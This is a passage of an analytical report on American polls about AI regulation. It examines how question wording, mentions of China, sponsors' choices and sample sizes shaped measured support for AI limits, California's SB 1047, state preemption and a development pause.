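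4. They answered the first question again, now with the word "Now" in front. Fifty percent chose limits, 33 percent speed and 17 percent didn't know.

Between the two versions, the only mention of a danger from fast development was as an answer option. The sequence is therefore close to a test of how far a one-sided case can push people. Support for limits fell 16 points, and its lead shrank from 47 points to 17.

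However, the design has no control group. When a pollster repeats a question a minute later, people may infer that they are supposed to reconsider, and some might have switched without hearing about China. The results by generation make it unlikely that this explains the whole shift.

| Generation | China the greater risk | For limits, first time | For limits, second time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
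| Baby boomers and older | 49 | 73 | 52 | −21 |
| Generation X | 44 | 65 | 46 | −19 |
| Millennials | 41 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Generation Z | 23 | 55 | 53 | −2 |

Support for limits fell most among the generations most worried about China and hardly moved among the youngest voters. Repetition alone could explain the shift only if it affected older voters much more than younger ones. Party mattered less, with support falling from 66 to 50 percent among Republicans and from 64 to 50 percent among Democrats.

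America's New Majority Project concludes in its summary that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions on AI development" but that rapid development remains a minority position. Both claims fit the data. Of all respondents, 43 percent thought Chinese leadership in AI was the greater risk, but only 33 percent then chose developing AI as quickly as possible, so at least 10 percent feared China more and still didn't want the fastest development.

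Two polls from 2026 mention China in the question. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which RMG Research conducted online on March 9–10, asked which was the bigger risk. Forty-three percent picked "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation". Thirty-three percent picked strict government regulations, which "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" in AI, and 23 percent were not sure. The question gives a consequence only for regulation, so respondents had to think of the dangers of unregulated AI themselves.

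Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a stronger result from Change Research, the polling firm where he works. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7. When they had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules, even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff. The article doesn't give the full question or the percentages. It also reports that in March 2025 a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, while a majority of the same sample supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress.

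Change Research and Napolitan may disagree less than the reports suggest. Of Napolitan's respondents, 23 percent were not sure, and 57 percent of the rest thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. If Change Research's voters could not answer "not sure", a majority of a similar public could easily have chosen that view.

### The split in the Politico Poll

The Politico Poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online with 2,064 American adults on September 13–15, 2026, seems to contradict most of these results. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that 63 percent saw "a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity". Yet they were "split" on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk.

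The 63 percent combines three groups reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026): 17 percent who thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Without the moderate group, the figure would be 37 percent. Someone who sees a moderate risk of catastrophe and also fears a Chinese lead can hesitate to support a slowdown without being inconsistent. People might also doubt that an American slowdown would reduce a risk that Chinese systems could create too.

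The poll also asked about a pause without mentioning China. Forty-eight percent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. So a pause fell short of majority support even when the question didn't mention falling behind. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent for continuing (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28. Support for a pause differed by 14 points between the two groups, while Democrats and Republicans differed by only six on Fox's question about the public interest.

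### Why one poll finds a split and another a majority

The table lists the items that have published percentages. The last column leaves out people who gave no preference.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Rival answer | Cautious | Rival | Cautious, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China | 80 | 19 | 81 |
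| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public, with slower innovation | Promote innovation, with more risk | 80 | 19 | 81 |
| America's New Majority Project, first time | Limits on development | Develop as quickly as possible | 66 | 19 | 78 |
| Demand Progress | More oversight, with slower progress | Faster progress, with less oversight | 54 | 23 | 70 |
| Politico Poll, no mention of China | Pause development | Continue for the benefits | 48 | 31 | 61 |
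| America's New Majority Project, after the China questions | Limits on development | Develop as quickly as possible | 50 | 33 | 60 |
| Napolitan News Service | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation is the bigger risk | 43 | 33 | 57 |

Differences in how the polls describe the cautious option probably account for much of the range. Support is highest for "careful development" and "protecting public interests", aims that few people reject, and lower for government oversight, strict regulations or a pause, which require action from a government or company. Most of these polls present slowing down as a drawback of a safety policy, while the Politico question presents it as the policy itself, with falling behind as the drawback. People who accept some delay as a side effect of safety tests have not thereby agreed to delay for its own sake.

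A pollster can also present the cautious option as the one that protects national security. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would get extremely powerful AI first. As TIME reported, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the country. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose it. Both options could appeal to voters worried about China, so the result doesn't show that those voters would put safety ahead of competition.

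Naming China matters most when the question or its lead-up presents a Chinese lead as the result of caution. Fox's December question named China without making that link, and four in five voters chose careful development. When the New Majority Project made the link explicit, support for limits fell by 16 points among the same people. Caution still stayed ahead in every row of the table. Change Research's majority also suggests that caution can keep its lead when a question names the tradeoff, but the article reports only "a majority", so we can't tell how much support was lost.

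Differences in how certain the loss is explain little of the gap between these polls, because all of them present it as only possible. In the New Majority Project's question, slowing down "could lead to" Chinese leadership; in Napolitan's, regulation "might allow" it; and Politico and Change Research both describe the loss as potential. No poll specifies how far behind the United States would fall, or for how long, so some respondents may imagine a delay of a few months and others permanent Chinese dominance. The majorities for caution are therefore evidence about whether people accept a risk of falling behind, not about what they would choose if they were sure of losing.

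The rest of the variation comes from the option to be undecided. Support for the cautious answer varies by 37 points, but support for the rival answer varies by only 14, from 19 to 33 percent. Fox's interviewers recorded almost no undecided voters, while Demand Progress and Napolitan each recorded 23 percent. Timing may also have affected Politico's split. Its interviews began just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together and President Trump had opposed the idea, which gave voters a partisan cue that those in the earlier polls lacked.

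### Experiments on the price

A split-ballot experiment would directly measure the effect of a trade-off clause. But the published results from Fox News, Demand Progress and Napolitan include only one version of each question, and the New Majority Project showed both of its versions to every respondent.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that comes close to testing this, but it randomised what people read before the questions and kept the "even if" clauses the same. Some Americans saw only a short introduction about an AI arms race. Others also read a short news article that argued for staying ahead of China, warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race".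 The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

The article in favour of staying ahead made little difference. Only the article warning about war, which quoted Elon Musk, had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. In the New Majority Project's poll, by contrast, the case for speed changed many people's answers. But that poll asked about civilian limits, and its respondents had to weigh China against rapid development before they answered again, which may persuade more than reading an article.

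The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, or practically zero. If people had accepted that cooperation and military investment were rivals, those who agreed with one statement would usually have rejected the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. Many respondents evidently saw no conflict, although each statement named a trade-off. Some of them may have agreed with everything, which would also raise the correlation.

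Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment randomised which goal each proposal put first, and proposals that put safety first won 12 points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents were not told that putting safety first would lose the country its lead, so the experiment measures which goal they prefer, but not whether they would accept that loss.

A survey can also present the price as an argument rather than as a clause in the question. The University of Maryland's 2025 survey did this, and majorities saw merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Before giving their view, respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had reviewed. On AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor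 the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, and between 77 and 84 percent found those in favour convincing. After reading both sides, 79 percent supported a government test before such programs come into use, and 78 percent supported audits afterwards.

The same survey asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including one that the United States could give its enemies an advantage by constraining itself. Seventy-four percent still favoured the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024. These respondents had read about this possible drawback, so they are less likely to have missed it than people answering an "even if" question. But they had also read the arguments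 for the treaty, so we can't tell from this survey how the drawback alone would have affected support. A treaty also binds other countries, so it would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than an American slowdown would.

A pollster with 4,000 respondents could measure the price properly. The question might be whether the federal government should require independent safety tests before companies release powerful AI, with four random groups of 1,000 seeing different endings:

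- no clause
- "even if that slows American companies down"
- "even if that might let China take the lead in AI"
- "although that would let China take the lead in AI"

A gap of about five points between any two groups would be larger than chance normally produces. Everyone would then say whether they expected the tests to have that effect and how much they would mind if they did. These answers would separate people who accept the effect from people who don't expect it.

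## Do sponsors get the results they want?

Trade associations, companies and campaign groups pay for many of the polls on AI policy, and the results they publish usually support their position. That doesn't prove that they distorted anything, since groups also tend to commission polls on subjects where they expect the public to agree with them. A sponsor effect is a difference in results that comes from who commissions the poll. It can arise in four ways:

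- The sponsor chooses the questions and their wording.
- The sponsor chooses the polling firm and the people it interviews.
- The sponsor decides which results to publish, and when.
- Respondents find out who is paying and change their answers.

California's SB 1047 is a good case for studying whether sponsors get the results they want, because groups on both sides paid for polls on the bill within a few months of each other. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to Bustamante in a legal newsletter.

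### Seven polls on one bill

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the poll by David Binder Research. Bold Decision's memo named no client, but The American Prospect identified the client as the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, ran three polls alone and a fourth with a critic of the bill. The July results come from Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the early August results from AIPI's *Poll* and the September results from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

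| Sponsor, 2024 dates and sample | What respondents read about the bill | Arguments | Answers offered | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; May 18–22; 800 likely California voters | Safety tests before release; safeguards against harms such as blackouts and biological weapons; enforcement by the attorney general | None | Only total and strong support published | 77 support |
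| AIPI; July 9; 1,000 Californians | Safety tests; liability for catastrophic harm after inadequate precautions | For: cyberattacks, biological weapons. Against: lost innovation, red tape, companies leaving | Support; oppose; not sure | 59–20, 22 not sure |
| AIPI; August 4–5; 1,000 California voters | Not in the press release | Not in the press release | Not in the press release | 65–25 |
| California Chamber of Commerce; August 9–12; 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency; fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups | Against only: companies, investment and jobs leaving | Support; neutral; oppose | 28–46, 26 neutral |
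| Economic Security Project Action; September 11–13; 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | None | Support; oppose; not sure | 78–12, 10 not sure |
| Same poll, next question | Governor must sign or veto the bill | None | Sign it; reject it | 80–20 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball; September 13–14; 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits and certification; a new state board; civil suits by the attorney general | Against: concentration of power, harm to open-source AI. For: cyberattacks, biological weapons | Support; oppose; apparently also not sure | 62–25 |

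AIPI's third poll, from late August, found 70 percent support, but The American Prospect doesn't give its sample or the share opposed. Economic Security Project Action also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75 percent of Latino voters supported the bill.

Supporters of the bill reported between 59 and 80 percent in favour, and its opponent reported 28 percent. In the supporters' polls whose wording is known, 77, 78 and 80 percent were in favour when respondents read no opposing argument, and 59 and 62 percent when they did.

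AIPI's figures are more stable than they look. Among people who took a side, 75 percent supported the bill in July, 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in September. Among all respondents, support rose by six points between July and early August, but opposition also rose by five because fewer people said "not sure".

AIPI's method may have changed between those two polls. Support for safety measures, cybersecurity protections, emergency shutdown and liability rose by nine or ten points each in under four weeks. Opinion rarely moves that evenly across separate provisions. Different answer options or a different sample would more likely explain the rise, though the press release mentions neither.

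### The Chamber's question and the supporters' question

Before the Chamber's pollster mentioned SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The poll's description of the bill referred to "orders from state bureaucrats" but didn't explain what the bill was supposed to prevent.

The question's most misleading part was its claim that small startups could face huge fines. Garrison Lovely, in an American Prospect article sympathetic to the bill, points out that SB 1047 covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. A Chamber representative replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted its financial penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

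When the interviews took place, Wiener's bill did include a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. He removed it on August 15, three days after the last interview. So the poll that the Chamber promoted just before the Assembly's vote on August 28 measured opinions of an earlier version of the bill.

Rosenblatt's memo also presents the pollster's argument as the public's opinion. It says voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five published questions asked whether voters had that concern. They had only read about it in the description of the bill.

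Even so, the Chamber didn't get a majority against the bill. Compared with AIPI's September poll, support was 34 points lower, but opposition was only 21 points higher, and the share taking no side was 13 points higher. If the two samples were similar, the one-sided description left many potential supporters neutral instead of opposed.

The supporters' question was also one-sided. It mentioned dangers and safeguards but no drawbacks or objections. Among people who took a side, 87 percent supported the bill in the YouGov poll, compared with 71 percent in the September AIPI poll and 38 percent in the Chamber's. If the September poll is a fair reference point, the Chamber's question lowered support about twice as much as the supporters' question raised it. That comparison is rough, because support had less room to rise than to fall and YouGov's sample was national.

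### A question written by both sides

AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, agreed the questions for the September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation and opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed the bill, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", a term for research that people on opposing sides design together.

Their first question listed the bill's requirements, followed by opponents' fear that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons came last. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) supported it.

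Ball's involvement seems to have improved the opposition's case. In AIPI's July question, one of the opponents' points was that supporters were "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than a reason to vote against a bill. The September question replaced it with a substantive argument about competition and safety research. Yet support among people who took a side fell only from 75 to 71 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

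This is good evidence that AIPI's earlier majority did not depend on wording that only supporters of the bill would accept. It also makes the Chamber's result hard to defend as a neutral measure of opinion. Both pollsters interviewed about 1,000 likely California voters online, a month apart, yet their results for support differed by 34 points. The bill's amendments and the public campaign over it may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

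Joint drafting has limits. Ball represented only himself, and he argued about open-source AI while the Chamber argued about jobs, so a question written with the Chamber might have found less support. Two experts can also agree on a question that many respondents struggle with. Their question ran to nearly 150 words and included the bill's full title, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation". People who skimmed the rest could have supported the bill for its name, as some did with the Monetary Control Act in Schuman and Presser's experiments.

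Nor does agreement on the wording settle which result to emphasise. The same respondents gave smaller leads to the bill's supporters on later questions:

- 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents after reading further arguments, including that the federal government should handle long-term risks.
- 48 percent sided with supporters and 33 percent with opponents after reading lists of public figures and organisations on each side.

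AIPI's headline used the first question, where supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one. On the third, the ratio was about 1.5 to one.

Sponsors' polls and a jointly written question also covered whether California or the federal government should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent said policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level and 25 percent chose the state level. In AIPI's July poll, 57 percent said California should lead on regulating AI and 16 percent said it should avoid harsh regulations. The joint question asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47 percent said yes, while 34 percent wanted only federal regulation.

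These answers are compatible, because a voter can prefer federal rules and still want California to act if Congress doesn't. The Chamber's question didn't mention that Congress might do nothing, and AIPI's didn't mention the federal government. Each question omitted the consideration that would have weakened its sponsor's result.

The Program for Public Consultation uses a less demanding version of joint drafting, in which experts on each side review its briefings and arguments. Reviewers can catch unfair descriptions, but they don't choose the questions, so an opponent has less influence than Ball had.

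### Choosing a firm and a sample

Sponsors also choose who does the interviewing. Two of the SB 1047 polls give a rough test of how much this mattered, because David Binder Research and YouGov used almost identical descriptions of the bill. Binder reached Californians by telephone, email and text message, using contact details from the voter file. Four months later, YouGov surveyed its online panel nationwide. Binder found 77 percent support and YouGov found 78 percent.

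The match could be partly luck, since the effects of the state, the month and the interviewing method might have cancelled out. But the match makes it unlikely that the choice of firm or sample produced much of the 50-point gap between these polls and the Chamber's.

A sponsor can also choose a population for its political value. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) announced a survey of voters in the California district of Jay Obernolte, one of the two House members behind the federal AI bill. According to the group, majorities there opposed his efforts to weaken the state's AI protections. Such a result can put pressure on him, but it is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

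Published results may not show all of a firm's influence. If a sponsor can choose between a firm that objects to loaded questions and one that doesn't, the effect of that choice will look like an effect of wording.

### Choosing what to publish

Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's result before the Chamber published the full poll. Readers learned that more voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it, but they couldn't see what those voters had read about the bill. The American Prospect reports that the Chamber quietly added the full results later, apparently that afternoon or evening. The delay was short, but it came just before the Assembly vote, when legislators were most likely to notice the figure.

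AIPI was more open. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) linked to the full July results when it announced them, two weeks after the interviews. But a sponsor can publish everything and still highlight the most favorable results. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* listed four of the bill's provisions, each with 70 to 74 percent support. It left out the Frontier Model Division (53 percent), a public computing platform (54) and rules for cloud providers (59). It also left out the question on whether legislators should vote for the bill; 47 percent said they should and 15 percent said they should not.

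The press release also appears to contain an error. It says that 73 percent wanted companies to test large models for dangerous capabilities, but the full results show 67 percent for testing and 73 percent for emergency shutdown. Anyone could find the discrepancy because AIPI had published the questionnaire.

Economic Security Project Action announced the 80 percent result from the sign-or-reject question instead of the 78 percent from the question before it. Fortune (2024) cited the YouGov poll's figure as "nearly 80%" in its report on the veto.

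TechNet, the technology trade association, chose between two results for the same question. Its polling firm, Morning Consult, surveyed 2,065 registered voters on June 3–4, 2025. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71 percent preferred a single national policy on AI development to 50 separate state policies. They then answered nine more items, most of which included a reason to dislike state laws, such as the risk of losing to China or the burden on startups. Only one sentence gave the case for letting states lead. When the poll repeated the first question with the words "After learning more", 76 percent chose the national policy.

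TechNet (2025) announced the 76 percent figure and said that it came after people had heard about the options. TechNet's chief executive, Moore (2025), left out that qualification when writing that 76 percent of voters "support a single national policy" and that the public was sending Congress a clear message. In November 2025 the figures were 71 percent at first and 75 percent later, and TechNet (2025) again announced the later one.

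The extra items added only four or five points, much less than the 16-point shift in the New Majority Project's poll about China. TechNet's first answer was already high, perhaps because it followed two questions about winning the AI race with China and the value of a national standard.

Sponsors can also leave whole polls unpublished, and outsiders don't know how often they do. Publishing only the highest of several identical polls would inflate measured support slightly. If true support is 50 percent and a group runs five polls of 1,000 people, the highest result will be about 1.8 points too high on average, or about 2.4 points with ten polls. A group that tries several wordings and publishes the most favourable result can inflate the figure far more. In AIPI's July poll, support for the bill or one of its parts ranged from 47 to 74 percent among the same people on the same day.

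### When respondents know who is paying

None of the published questions on SB 1047 named the sponsor. Respondents might still have guessed that the sponsor had an interest in the bill and given the answer they thought the sponsor wanted.

Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, tested whether knowing the sponsor affects answers. They used a control questionnaire and four others. Two presented a university as the sponsor and two a marketing firm, and one version in each pair made the sponsor more prominent (*Reproduction Files for 'Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias'*, 2019). Leeper and Thorson looked for signs that people were making little effort, trying to please the researchers or giving socially acceptable answers. They found no evidence that the sponsor or respondents' experience with online surveys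 affected the quality of responses.

This is reassuring about academic surveys but only indirectly relevant to advocacy polls. A university and a marketing firm have no obvious stake in most questions, so respondents had little reason to slant their answers for either. The disclosure "Paid for by the California Chamber of Commerce" would give respondents a better idea of which answers the sponsor wants.

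A broader study makes it less likely that respondents try to please whoever is asking. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five online experiments with more than 12,000 participants. They told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and this did not change the results. However, they measured differences between experimental groups, whereas a poll reports a single percentage. A tendency to please the sponsor could raise that percentage without affecting the differences between groups.

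Naming a policy's supporters and critics can change how people answer. AIPI and Ball's question about public figures listed Elon Musk and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters, and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi among its critics. On the first question, Democrats had been 15 points more favourable to the bill than Republicans. On the question with the names, the gap was three points, with 50 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans siding with the supporters. Pelosi's opposition would have given Democrats a reason to hesitate, but the question also included new arguments, so the names may not explain the whole change.

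Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 24–25 poll of 2,257 likely voters that shows how a sponsor can use partisan cues. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, 57 percent of Democrats said yes and 30 percent said no. It then told Democrats that the bill to stop states from doing so came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress. Asked what Democratic leaders should do, 71 percent wanted them to oppose the bill and 14 percent to support it.

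Some of that difference may come from asking about party leaders instead of the policy. Demand Progress asked the question only of self-identified Democrats, so the poll can't show whether mentioning Trump would have moved Republicans the other way.

### Should states make their own AI laws?

Results of polls on preemption, or barring states from regulating AI, also differ according to their sponsors' positions. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, led a coalition against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies has also campaigned against preemption. TechNet wants a single national standard.

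| Sponsor, dates and sample | Question | Favourable to state laws | Unfavourable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media; released May 29, 2025; 1,022 voters | Provision in the budget bill to stop states regulating AI for ten years | 59 | Not published | Not published |
| TechNet; June 3–4, 2025; 2,065 registered voters | A single national policy, or 50 states "mandating their own development policies" | 29 | 71 | Not offered |
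| TechNet; November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | Same question | 29 | 71 | Not offered |
| Demand Progress; November 24–25, 2025; 2,257 likely voters | States should, or should not, be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52 | 35 | 12 |
| Demand Progress, later in the same poll; 1,529 of those voters | A national minimum that states can add to, or a single standard that they can't | 53 | 34 | 13 |
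| Institute for Family Studies; November 2025; 1,000 people | Congress adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | 57 | 19 | 24 |

The first result comes from Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), which paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. The same survey shows how much a sponsor can gain from a favourable statement. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 78 percent agreed with that statement, but only 50 percent opposed the provision itself, and 31 percent supported it.

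The question in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* was more neutral, but it too mentioned only what Congress would block, not the national rules that might replace state laws. The institute later surveyed almost 6,200 people and tried to make every question neutral (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Nationally, 62 percent said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

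Toscano and Stone cite respondents' complaints that the survey favoured the AI industry as evidence that it wasn't biased against AI companies. This is weak evidence, since people who hate AI may see bias in any question that doesn't condemn it. The survey's results closely match those of the other polls by opponents of preemption, but that doesn't rule out bias either, because the institute still chose what to ask.

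TechNet's question design helped its side in several ways. The alternative to a national policy was 50 states "mandating" policies, which sounds chaotic. People couldn't answer "not sure", and questions about competition with China came first. TechNet also seems to have tested its language. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 958 people read that "individual states" should not control AI development for the whole country, and another 1,020 read the same about "large states like California or Texas". Disagreement was 17 percent with the first version and 23 percent with the second, a gap larger than chance would normally produce, so TechNet would do better not to name the states if it wanted agreement.

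The order of Demand Progress's questions also favoured its position. Before respondents compared a national minimum with a single standard, they read about the excessive influence of technology companies and a Republican attempt to put preemption into the defence bill. About a third of the original sample was also missing by then. If people who disliked the questions were more likely to leave, the remaining group would have leaned towards Demand Progress's position.

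Yet the two November polls may reflect much the same public opinion. If Demand Progress's figures are correct, then out of 100 voters, 34 want a single standard, 53 want a national minimum that states can add to, and 13 are unsure. TechNet's poll offered no middle option. If all 34 chose its national policy, 37 of the other 66 would also have to choose it to reach 71 percent. That is plausible, because people who want a national minimum also want national rules, and the unsure had to pick something.

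Other answers support this reading. In Common Sense Media's survey, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's November poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial for companies operating in several states, and that individual states could still deal with their own residents' concerns. Since 71 percent of the same respondents chose a single national policy, at least 41 percent (71 + 70 − 100) must have given both answers. TechNet can count those people as supporters of national rules, but not of a ban on state laws.

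## How far does support move when the format changes?

Support varies even more across questions about pausing or slowing AI than across questions about state laws, including in polls by firms and universities that have not taken a side. Since 2023, polls have found between 21 and 69 percent support for some kind of halt. The lowest figure comes from an AI Policy Institute question that offered a choice between a temporary ban and mandatory standards, and the highest from a YouGov poll in April 2023. These polls differ in too many ways to show how much of the spread comes from their wording, but YouGov ran an experiment on the effect of wording within days of its first poll on the subject.

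### YouGov's three versions

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the idea. YouGov told them the number of signatories and cited the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Forty-one percent strongly supported a pause, 28 percent somewhat supported it, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were not sure.

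The question gave only the signatories' side, so YouGov tested whether that had raised support. On April 7–11 it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the question.

| Version | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final sentence only | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| The original question, with the letter | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| The letter, plus critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits | 60 | 20 | 20 |

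Some later accounts give the first figure as 58 percent. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for the versions it tried.

The numbers are close, but only about 333 people saw each version. The gap between the first two versions is four points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the results are consistent with the letter raising support by 11 points or lowering it by three.

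Even respondents who weren't shown the letter had some context, because everyone in the survey had already answered questions about the end of the human race, including how likely AI was to cause it. A mention of "profound risks" probably adds little for people who have just been thinking about extinction. If the pause question had come first, the letter might have made more difference.

### How many people an experiment needs

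Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To compare two versions of a question whose true levels of support are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96, also used in the margin of error, limits false alarms to 5 percent of experiments in which the wording makes no difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. If true support is 60 percent with one wording and 55 percent with another, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per version.

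Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares the gap. The table compares what the formula requires with what an experiment of YouGov's size could detect.

| True support with each wording | People needed per version | Chance of detecting the gap with 333 per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 percent | 380 | 74 percent |
| 60 and 55 percent | 1,530 | 26 percent |
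| 60 and 57 percent | 4,230 | 12 percent |
| 60 and 58 percent | 9,480 | 8 percent |

YouGov's experiment could rule out a very large effect of the letter, but it would have missed a five-point effect about three times in four. It would have needed about 4,600 people across its three versions to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 333 people per version, a gap has to reach about 7.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is five points, every significant result from an experiment of this size will therefore be too large. A reader who sees only the significant results will think that wording matters more than it does.

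### The same words a week later

The largest gap in YouGov's data is between two groups who answered the same question. The original wording got 69 percent support on April 3 and 61 percent on April 7–11, while opposition rose from 13 to 19 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, even with the small group in the second poll.

Support for a pause may have been lower in the second poll because the letter had faded from the news, because the second poll had many more questions than the first poll's three, or because it left out adults who aren't citizens. The questions asked before the one about a pause also differed, but if thinking about extinction makes people more cautious, that difference should have raised support in the second poll. Concern about AI ending the human race was 46 percent in both polls, so whatever lowered support for a pause did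 not make people less worried about that.

Support was 69 percent in YouGov's first poll and 57 percent on the shorter question in its second. YouGov's experiment suggests that wording accounts for only about four of those 12 points, and even those could be chance. If YouGov had asked only the shorter question in the second poll, the obvious explanation for the drop would have been that the first question was one-sided.

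### Other versions of the pause

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral version later in April 2023. It surveyed 2,444 American adults from the online panel Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. Its question said "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders", and offered a neutral option. Fifty-one percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

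Rethink Priorities found support nine points lower than in YouGov's version that presented both sides, and thought that its own more neutral wording might explain the drop. Mentioning critics had lowered support by only one point in YouGov's poll, but the question called them only "critics", while it cited more than 1,000 technology leaders on the other side. Rethink Priorities gave the two sides equal standing, which could have made the opposing view more persuasive.

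The neutral option probably explains less of the gap. About 20 percent took no side in YouGov's version and 24 percent in Rethink Priorities'. Among those who took a side, 75 percent of YouGov's respondents and 67 percent of Rethink Priorities' supported a pause, so some of the gap remains. It could come from the wording or the panel.

Another question in the same survey suggests that Prolific's members are not simply more opposed to restricting AI. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70 percent said yes and 21 percent said no. When Monmouth University asked an almost identically worded question in January 2023, 55 percent were in favour and 41 percent against, so support was 15 points higher in the Prolific sample.

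Answer options can have a much larger effect. When Monmouth asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 9 percent expected more good, 41 percent more harm and 46 percent equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, and 48 percent expected more good, 31 percent more harm and 19 percent an even balance. People who expected slightly more good than harm may have chosen "equal" on Monmouth's coarser scale. But Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have put people off, so the 39-point difference in the share expecting more good can't be attributed to the scale alone.

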